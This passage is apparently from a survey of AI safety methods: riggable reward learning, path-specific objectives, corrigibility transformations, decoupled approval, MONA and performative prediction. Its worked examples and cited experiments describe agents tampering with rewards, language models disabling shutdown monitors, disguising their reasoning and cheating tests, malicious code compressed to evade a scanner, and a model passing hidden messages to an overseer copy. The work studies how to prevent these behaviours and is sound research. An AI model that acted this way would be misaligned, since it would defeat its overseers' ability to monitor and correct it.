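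An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The two functions remain equally likely, but the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

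A riggable process can lead an agent to make a choice that is worse than an alternative by every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the reward by one point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have given a higher reward for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this defect after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process has it.

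They also show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximize the reward that will be written in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximize the reward that would have been written there if nobody had turned it on.

To test this, they trained agents with Q-learning in a small gridworld. The father was one square from the start, the mother was two squares away in the other direction, and the money and a stethoscope were next to the start. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say. The table gives the reward under that career.

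| What the agent expects the parents to say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

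In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids a question whose answer it already knows, because the answer would commit it to the career that pays less. In the third row, the result depends on defining the mother as right, which builds the default policy's judgment into the scoring.

### Bad ways of learning and ignored corrections

Claims 4 and 5 are weaker than the result for TI-ignoring agents, because they leave an incentive to gather information. An agent with this incentive may use bad means, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user about their preferences. Uninfluenceability prevents an agent from steering what it learns, but not from speeding up its learning in this way.

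These agents may also ignore real corrections. A direct learner disregards any update it judges uninformative, and that judgment depends on the likelihood. The agent can't learn the likelihood from data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify it. A common choice assumes that people pursue what they want more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with.

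A counterfactual agent can instead learn how people update the reward function, provided that they respond the same way in the real world and in the imagined one. But it ignores any update that people would not have made under π^safe. Suppose engineers notice a flaw in the reward function only because they see the agent acting on it. Under π^safe the agent would never have acted on the flaw and nobody would have fixed it, so the agent ignores the fix.

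Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The combined design lets people modify the process and relies on the agent to ignore those changes when it plans.

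### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea from the reward function to any part of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means. They call such a part delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily cause harm through it. Examples are a person's political beliefs and the computer that stores the reward function.

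Let S be the ordinary part of the state, D the delicate part, and a the action under consideration. The designer chooses a default action and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it, which gives the values D̄. A simulation then works out the rewards from action a with the delicate part held at those values:

$$\sum_t R\big(S_t(a),\,D_t(a)\big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_t R\big(S_t(a,\bar D),\,\bar D_t\big)$$

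Since D̄ doesn't depend on a, the diagram for this objective has no path from the action to the delicate part, so the agent has no incentive to control that part. Effects through the ordinary part still count, however distant. One-step training is less selective because it removes the incentive to control anything after the current step, as *MONA* (2025) proves for its own one-step scheme.

In the paper's main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, pushing doesn't open the short path in the simulation, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1. If a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent then takes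 the short path, because the objective now starts from the person's new position.

A recommender example shows the difference from one-step training. Item X earns 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 later. Item Y earns 0.4 now and 0.9 later, because it changes the reader's tastes. Item Z earns 0.3 now and 0.8 later, because it has a sequel that the reader will want to see without any change in tastes. The designer treats tastes as delicate. If the reader's tastes stayed the same, Y would earn only 0.5 later.

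| Item | Now | Later | Full total | One-step score | Later, at unchanged tastes | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Full optimization picks Y, one-step optimization picks X, and the path-specific objective picks Z because it gives Y no credit for changing the reader's tastes but still credits Z for the sequel.

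### The causal model, the baseline and the dividing line

The figure of 0.5 for Y's later clicks has to come from a model, because no reader ever sees Y and keeps their old tastes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, no experiment can determine effects along selected paths without further assumptions. Designers can compute these effects in a simulator, but they have to approximate them for real readers.

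Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that a learned model may bring the manipulation back. In their example, a game's matchmaking system chooses opponents, and players who lose to an expensive weapon tend to buy it. To prevent manipulation, the designer scores the system on the purchases predicted from each player's original opinion of the weapons. But losing to a mace both raises a player's opinion of maces and teaches them how to use one. Because these changes always occur together in the data, a model that predicts purchases from the player's knowledge alone fits just as well. That model still predicts a sale after the designer resets the opinion, so the system keeps matching players against mace owners.

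One of the researchers behind the criticized scheme replied that a missing incentive never meant the variable was safe from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. He seems right, since the proof holds for the diagram the designer drew, and the learned model needn't follow that diagram. Another commenter suggested also resetting the player's knowledge, which weakens the system's ability to sell anything.

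The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has a related problem if its model of the reader learns from past clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if readers started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would adapt, and then the recommender would too, which is a sign that the system influences readers in a goal-directed way.

The baseline also matters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how the delicate variable usually develops, or holding it at its current value. Suppose the baseline for the recommender is the platform's old algorithm, which was already shifting tastes toward Y. Y's later clicks then count as 0.9, and if the scores for X and Z stay the same, Y again has the highest score, 1.3. The agent has no incentive to change the reader's tastes, because its objective treats them as changing anyway, but it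 still picks the item that changes them.

Holding tastes fixed avoids this but treats every change as irrelevant, including changes a reader would welcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define alignment when an AI can influence people's preferences. It finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

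The designer also has to decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If wanting the sequel counts as a change of taste, and Z would earn only 0.5 later without it, Z's total falls to 0.8 and X wins.

### Why indifference does not protect a variable

Like a learner with a hidden incentive, an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the variable it ignores, so the agent in the ice cream example would leave the person in the river. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require what they call stability: actions not aimed at the delicate variable must be unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not through random handling. In their simulated recommender, readers' preferences drifted even when the system chose topics at random, because the simulated readers grew more interested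 in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift but could not stop it.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which also covers variables that an agent predictably affects as a side effect of its best plan. Blocking a path may leave this incentive in place. For example, if the articles that most interest a reader also happen to be radicalizing, a recommender that ignores the reader's beliefs will still show those articles.

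Shutdown poses the same problem. The causal indifference algorithm in *Human Control* (2023) scores each policy on how well it does the task if the human's instruction is to continue and how well it shuts down if the instruction is to stop, then picks the policy with the highest sum. The designer imposes each instruction in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by influencing which one it receives. But the proof that people can then safely shut the agent down assumes that an indifferent agent will leave the human well enough informed to give the right instruction, even though the objective doesn't reward the agent for informing anyone.

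*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) goes slightly beyond indifference. Here "corrigible" means having no incentive to avoid changes that people make through designated channels. Hudson lets the agent refuse such changes freely, then rewards each action with its predicted long-term value as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Disabling the off switch takes time and has no advantage over refusing, so the best action is to do the task directly and accept. The agent optimizes this reward one step at a time, and long-term effects count only through the prediction. Hudson proves that, for almost any original goal, the new goal is corrigible and pursuing it loses no performance before the first requested change, provided that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

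Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to do so. Models that learned they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% under the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated on the tests about 92% of the time, because the transformation keeps any flaws in the original goal. The experiment didn't involve training, so it shows only that the models can follow such a goal when the prompt describes it.

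Even in theory, Hudson's agent has no reason to avoid disabling the off switch by accident, or on purpose if doing so wouldn't lower its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes keeping the switch accessible one of the agent's goals. It ranks the goals so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one, and it puts the task last. This gives the agent a reason to protect the switch, but the designer has to specify what counts as access to it, and indifference methods were meant to avoid that requirement.

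## Proofs about training on an overseer's approval

In approval schemes, an overseer, usually a person, decides which later effects of an action count, whereas path-specific objectives use a causal model for this. The overseer forecasts where the action will lead and gives it a score that includes the forecast. Training credits each action only with its own score, so later events don't have to affect that credit.

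### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this idea in 2014 under the name approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If it plays chess, it makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even where it could find better ones. Its decisions are therefore limited by the weaker of the agent and the overseer. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could fix it, whereas an agent whose overseer rates carelessly just does careless work.

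The ratings need to reflect how much better or worse an action is than the alternatives. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If crossing a bridge that collapses is rated −1,000 instead of 0, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

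Rating every action would take too much of the overseer's time, so Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* sketches a way to rate only a few. With 99% probability, the system carries out the action that one learner proposes. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal, and a human operator then scores both learners' outputs. Because only scored outputs count, the learners effectively choose as if every output will be scored.

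### Tampering within a single action

In a standard training loop, the approval for an action arrives after the agent has taken it. If the action changes how the system records the score, the agent gets credit for that change too. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, write the recorded score as the overseer's true approval δ plus a corruption c that depends on the state s′ that the action leads to. An agent that optimizes one step at a time then learns to choose

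$$\arg\max_a \; \delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'} \mid s,a\right]$$

Suppose the agent can either do honest work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score the system records. The system then records 1 for work and 10 for pressing, so training reinforces pressing even though the overseer correctly gave it the lower approval.

One-step credit still removes part of the problem, because the agent gains nothing by going out of its way to find a button. In a simulated 3D world called REALab, agents trained on ordinary approval tampered only when their normal route took them past an opportunity. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one-step training may be enough if all such opportunities lie far from the routes the overseer approves of. They expect this to be less reliable when each action is large. For example, if each action is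 an instruction to a lower-level controller, one action could start a long sequence of movements that ends in tampering.

A simple remedy is to have the overseer score each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The score for pressing the button would then be recorded before anyone pressed it. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the wait. It builds on decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, introduced as a general name for methods where the agent can get feedback about situations other than the one it is in. In the version by Uesato and colleagues, the feedback is about the current state but concerns a separately chosen action, called the query. Each training step goes as follows:

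1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π and carries it out, which leads to the state s′.
3. It draws a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
4. The overseer scores k as an action in state s, and the system records that score plus any corruption in s′.
5. Training multiplies the recorded score by the gradient of log π(k | s) and adjusts the parameters in that direction.

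The update changes the probability of the query, whatever the agent actually did. If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary approval training. In the button example, there are four possible combinations:

| Action taken | Query | Approval of the query | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Press | Press | 0 | 10 |

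Ordinary approval training produces only the first and last rows, so it compares an approval of 1 for work with 10 for pressing. Decoupled approval produces all four rows. If both actions are equally likely, approval averages 6 for queries about work and 5 for queries about pressing, so training makes work more likely. The same holds at any other probability p of pressing. The button adds 10p on average to the approval for both kinds of query, so work averages 1 + 10p, pressing averages 10p, and the difference is always 1.

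### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes that the corruption is additive and query-independent. In other words, each state adds a fixed amount to the recorded score, and the amount is the same whatever the query was. The expected update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

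The second part is a product of two averages because the corruption depends on the action, and the agent draws the query independently of the action. The last average is the sum of π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) over all queries, which equals the sum of the gradients of the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The second part is therefore zero, which leaves the update that approval training would make if nobody could tamper with the scores.

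The cancellation holds only on average. When a query about pressing coincides with an actual press, the system records 10 and the update strengthens pressing. When a query about work coincides with a press, the added 10 strengthens work instead. So tampering no longer biases training, but it still adds noise.

Uesato and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. An algorithm has aligned update incentives if its expected update does not lower expected approval in any state. It has aligned convergence incentives if training settles on a policy with the highest approval. They prove the first for a policy that mixes two fixed behaviours in adjustable proportions. The second holds when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, meaning it has no lower peaks where training could get stuck, but this concavity is not guaranteed for neural networks.

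Neither guarantee requires the overseer to recognize tampering. In the example, pressing the button gets 0 because it accomplishes nothing, and the overseer doesn't need to know what the button does. If training instead penalized detected tampering, the agent would still have an incentive to tamper in ways the detector misses. The proofs do assume that the overseer judges the work itself well enough that choosing the action with the highest approval at each step leads to the best long-term result. Decoupling makes that assumption harder to satisfy, because the overseer has to imagine what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

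### Corruption that favours particular queries

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the recorded score specifically for queries about themselves. For example, a chatbot's flattering reply might persuade the rater that flattery is good, and the rater would then score queries about flattery more generously than other queries.

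Suppose that pressing the button adds 10 only to the scores of queries about pressing. Queries about work now always score 1. Queries about pressing score 10 if the agent has just pressed the button and 0 otherwise, so they average 10p, where p is the probability that the agent presses. Decoupled approval reinforces pressing when 10p is greater than 1, so when p is greater than 0.1.

| Probability of pressing | Average score for work | Average score for pressing | Effect on pressing |
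|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | Becomes rarer |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Becomes more common |

The outcome therefore depends on where training starts. An agent that initially presses the button 5% of the time learns to stop, while one that starts at 20% learns to always press it. The threshold between these outcomes equals the difference in approval divided by the amount of inflation, so a button that added 1,000 would lower it to 0.001. Ordinary approval training has no threshold, because it records 10 for every press and so reinforces pressing no matter how rare it is. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that a weaker guarantee may hold if the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions.

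Other kinds of corruption affect training differently. If pressing replaces every score with 10, queries about work still score higher on average than queries about pressing, but the difference is 1 − p, so the update favours work but shrinks as pressing becomes more common. If pressing reverses the sign of every score, the difference is 1 − 2p, so training favours pressing once the agent presses more than half the time.

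### The correction that Q-learning needs

The proof above covers the policy gradient. Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for actions, can fail in the original button example even when the agent draws its queries independently and the corruption is the same for all of them.

Suppose the agent picks the action with the higher estimate nine times in ten, both as its action and as its query. While pressing has the higher estimate, the button adds 9 on average, so the estimate for pressing moves towards 9 and the estimate for work moves towards 10. The estimate for pressing rises much faster because the agent queries it nine times as often. When the estimate for work overtakes it, the agent switches to working. The button now adds only 1 on average, and the estimate for work, now updated more often, quickly falls towards 2. The estimate for pressing is still near 9, so the agent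 goes back to pressing.

Uesato and colleagues call this confounding. The action and the query are independent at any given moment, but both depend on the current policy, so they are correlated over training. To correct for this, they use importance sampling, dividing the size of each update by the probability that the agent would make that query. This makes updates from rare queries larger, and both estimates then follow the changing corruption at the same average rate. They prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval.

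They also ran each algorithm 100 times on the button example from random starting values. The table favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs of Q-learning on ordinary approval. The policy gradient needs no extra correction because the gradient of log π(k | s) already divides by the probability of k.

### Why some assumption is necessary

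A 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues proves that every training scheme needs an assumption about corruption. They consider an agent that must learn from recorded rewards between 0 and 1, where any true reward function and any corruption are possible. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would. They prove that the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

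The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, where the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value and the corruption is changed so that every recorded reward stays the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps.

Suppose that over 10 steps the best policy earns 8 and the worst earns 2. In the mirror image, the same policies earn 2 and 8. An agent that earns 7 in the original world earns 3 in the mirror image, 5 less than the best policy there. An agent that earns 5 in both worlds falls 3 short of the best policy in each. No agent can fall less than 3 short in both worlds, and 3 is half the gap of 6 between the best and worst policies.

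Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that records the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. That reward may come from a short circuit in the robot's sensor, but the reward for baking cakes might equally be the faulty one, and the recorded rewards aren't enough to determine which. The theorem still applies when the query is separated from the action, so Uesato and colleagues restrict the kinds of corruption they consider.

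### The MONA objective

MONA blocks credit between steps instead of within them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, three of the researchers who developed it, describe its aim as agents whose long-term plans humans can predict, without assuming that humans will notice when a plan is bad. It trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for step i, and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA can use rewards from the environment, and it credits the action the agent actually took.

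The overseer's forecast restores the useful foresight that one-step training discards. In the earlier example, a rater scores one answer now and another later. Answer A is plain, B puts the rater in a generous mood, C flatters, and D is a clarifying question that improves the next reply. Suppose the overseer expects a later score of 1 from a rater in an ordinary mood, or 5 if the agent has asked the clarifying question.

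| Answer | Score now | Actual later score | Overseer's forecast | Full credit | One-step credit | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Only MONA distinguishes B from D. It rejects B because the overseer sees no use in it, even if the overseer has never thought about raters' moods. But if no clarifying question is available, the flattering answer C still beats the honest answer, because C gains its advantage within a single step.

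The MONA paper gives an example of how this could work against deception. Suppose developers train an agent to earn money using a computer, and it discovers that it can email malicious code, but a scanner for outgoing email catches the code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the overseer doesn't approve of compressing the code, because it doesn't look like a useful step.

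*MONA* proves the general claim with the rule about paths in causal influence diagrams. An agent trained by MONA has a control incentive on the state its action produces and on that step's reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one on later states and rewards too. The proof is short because MONA's objective leaves out later rewards, so no path from the action runs through a later state or reward to anything the agent optimizes.

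When the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. In the button example, pressing would earn the extra 10 under MONA if the system recorded the score after the press. Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper within a step, but only for corruption that affects all queries alike. MONA needs no assumption about the form of the corruption, but it removes only the incentive to prepare for later steps.

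If the forecast equals the total future reward that the best policy would collect, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the total that some expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because the agent can choose a better action at each step than the expert would, whereas imitation at best matches the expert. However, performance here means recorded reward, so if the best way to earn that reward is a hack, a perfect forecast would lead the agent to the hack.

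### Longer horizons

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. The M-step version credits an action with the rewards of the next M steps and then adds the overseer's forecast for what follows:

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})$$

This cutoff can keep nearby rewards at nearly full value while removing later ones from the objective, which a discount factor alone cannot do. Rewards beyond the cutoff still have some influence when M is greater than 1, because the credit for the current action depends on how the agent will act at the next step, and training shapes that next action using rewards one step further ahead.

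A longer horizon usually brings higher reward and more opportunity for multi-step hacking, and in the simulated gridworld Camera Dropbox it made the hack more likely. But the MONA paper found no way to prove this as a general rule. In its counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The rewards could be 1, −10 and 100 on one path and 0, 9 and −100 on the other. The one-step agent would then prefer 1 to 0 and take the first path, while the two-step agent would prefer 9 to −9 and take the second.

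A short-sighted agent can set up a multi-step reward hack by accident if the preparation happens to score well on its own. *MONA* therefore doesn't guarantee that such hacks never occur, even with perfect optimization. The paper argues that these accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because few long sequences of actions produce results that look good but are bad.

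### Six ways to construct approval

The proofs depend on the overseer not using the actual consequences of an action to score it. *MONA* lists six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What the overseer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the overseer's own continuation | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help | The agent gets no credit for steps the overseer could not build on |
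| Forecast of the action's value | Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues, without watching it do so | The agent can still make a bad step look useful |
| A stronger predictor | Asks a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a hack, expect it to earn high reward and never mention that it is a hack |
| The overseer's continuation, carried out | Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
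| The agent's continuation in a simulator | Lets the agent finish and scores the result | Only hacks that depend on things missing from the simulator lose their reward |
| The agent's continuation in reality | Repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would make | All the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning return |

In the rater example, the last method would replace the overseer's forecast with the actual later score. B's total would rise to 5, equal to D's, and the block would have no effect. The designers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than coming up with one and carrying it out. The fourth failure occurred when the designers scored a language model's actions by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task. The language model learned to pass hidden information to the copy.

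### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that one-step training on approval has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback is that an overseer who rewards outcomes only has to recognize a good one, while an overseer who approves actions has to know in advance how each action will lead to one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from a simple rule for deciding who had won. To train it on approval, someone would have had to understand the advantages of its moves before it could learn them.

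Rohin Shah, who later became *MONA*'s senior author, replied that somebody has to forecast the long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait 100 years to reward an action. He preferred to leave the forecasting to the overseer, because developers can't yet trust an agent to judge what counts as good. *MONA* concedes that its method would have great difficulty producing AlphaGo's famous "Move 37", which top players first took for a blunder. In 2025 the method's designers advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

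Ngo's second argument is mathematical. For any approval function M, there is a reward function that makes ordinary far-sighted training arrive at the same behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 10, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4. An ordinary learner adds this to the discounted value of the next state, 9, and gets the original 5. The two training schemes therefore favour the same actions, and planning ahead would help an agent under either one. Ngo concluded that training an agent one step at a time doesn't make it think one step at a time, and Shah agreed.

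But Shah thought the equivalence left out the schemes' main benefit, which is how they respond to human error. A small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous strategy optimal, because the agent searches for whatever maximizes total reward. A small mistake in approval is less likely to do so, because a person would have to approve of the disastrous steps. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. A person who judged each action would not have approved of circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could also have penalized the circling through the reward. Neither side could prove its point, because the answer depends on whether people are better at judging actions or outcomes.

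The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence its own training. Ngo acknowledged that the two schemes diverge when it can, because an ordinary agent learns to seek out states where it can inflate its score, while a one-step agent learns only to exploit those states when it is already in them. He doubted that this mattered, since an agent is unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code. An agent that found out how would probably have already intended to do it, and developers need to prevent that intention from arising. This argument seems less convincing when the task itself offers ways to inflate the score. In *MONA*'s experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning did discover multi-step hacks, although the researchers had designed the tasks to make them possible.

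Ngo's last argument concerns manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include persuasive propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer must predict the paragraphs that follow. If the prediction is accurate enough, the overseer reads the propaganda in it, is swayed and gives the first paragraph more approval. If the prediction is too vague for that, Ngo argued, it is probably also too vague to train an agent on complicated work. For example, an overseer who wants a rocket must be able to predict months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

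The strength of this argument depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. If overseers predict how they would continue the novel themselves, they never imagine the agent's propaganda, but the agent can then learn only plans that the overseer could finish. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, suggested another way to avoid the problem: train the agent to imitate what the overseer would have written. Training would then score each paragraph on how closely it matches the overseer's version, and nobody would have to judge its effects. Ngo agreed that his argument doesn't cover this case, but doubted that imitation could compete with other ways of training.

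*MONA* cites Ngo's essay when it concedes that its guarantee covers only what training reinforces. An agent may still carry out a multi-step hack for some other reason. For example, if developers give a model a stable character, that character may lead it to pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never rewarded.

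## Proofs about predictors whose predictions change the outcome

Even a system that only makes predictions can have consequences, because publishing a forecast is an action that can change the outcome. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. A predictor trained for accuracy can therefore reduce its error by forecasting better or by making the world easier to forecast.

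*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast still comes true after publication. If both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate once its own effect is taken into account.

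### Stable and optimal predictions

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Most learning theory assumes that the data come from a source that the model can't affect. In their framework, the distribution of the data, D(θ), depends on the parameters θ of the model that developers have deployed. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D. There are then two ways to define the best model:

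$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

A stable model fits the data that its own deployment produces at least as well as any other model would fit those same data. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own deployment produces. The definition of stability works like a stop-gradient because it compares models while holding the data fixed.

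Developers can check stability by collecting data after deployment and testing whether another model fits them better. They can't check optimality this way, since the data don't show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. They distinguish "learning", which means fitting the current data better, from "steering", which means moving the data towards a distribution that is easier to fit. An optimal model may rely on both.

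### A forecast that pulls the outcome towards itself

Suppose that when a forecaster announces the probability p that a restaurant will be full, the restaurant fills with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p, because people like to go where others go. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the restaurant fills and p² if it doesn't. The expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

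The last term measures inaccuracy. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster that can't influence q can reduce only the inaccuracy, but this one can reduce the uncertainty too.

Substituting for q gives a total loss of 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is 0.1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. A learner that follows the full derivative, 0.6 − 1.2p, therefore moves away from 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1. If it predicts a full restaurant with certainty (p = 1), the restaurant fills 90% of the time. The forecast is off by 0.1, but the outcome is much more predictable than at p = 0.5.

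With a stop-gradient around q, the derivative is 2(p − q), which equals 0.4p − 0.2. Training then moves the forecast to 0.5 from either side. The loss there is 0.25, the highest possible in this example, but the forecast is accurate because the restaurant fills half the time.

The two gradients differ by the gain from steering the outcome. If the forecaster switched from 0.5 to 1, its loss on the data that the old forecast produced would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But the new forecast also changes q from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. With the stop-gradient, the forecaster gets no credit for this reduction.

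Repeated retraining has the same effect as a stop-gradient here. Developers often refit a model to the latest data, which in this example means announcing whatever frequency they observed after the last announcement. Starting from 0.9, the forecasts are 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and the distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

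$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. In the restaurant example γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.8, so the condition holds. The theorem also guarantees that after each round, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times its previous value, which is a factor of 0.8 in this example. Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Neural networks generally violate the curvature assumption, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

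Retraining can also overshoot. Suppose a road is clear with probability 1 − p when a navigation service announces that it will be clear with probability p. Starting from 0.9, full retraining alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Small gradient steps with a stop-gradient settle at 0.5, the only accurate forecast.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a reward for steering

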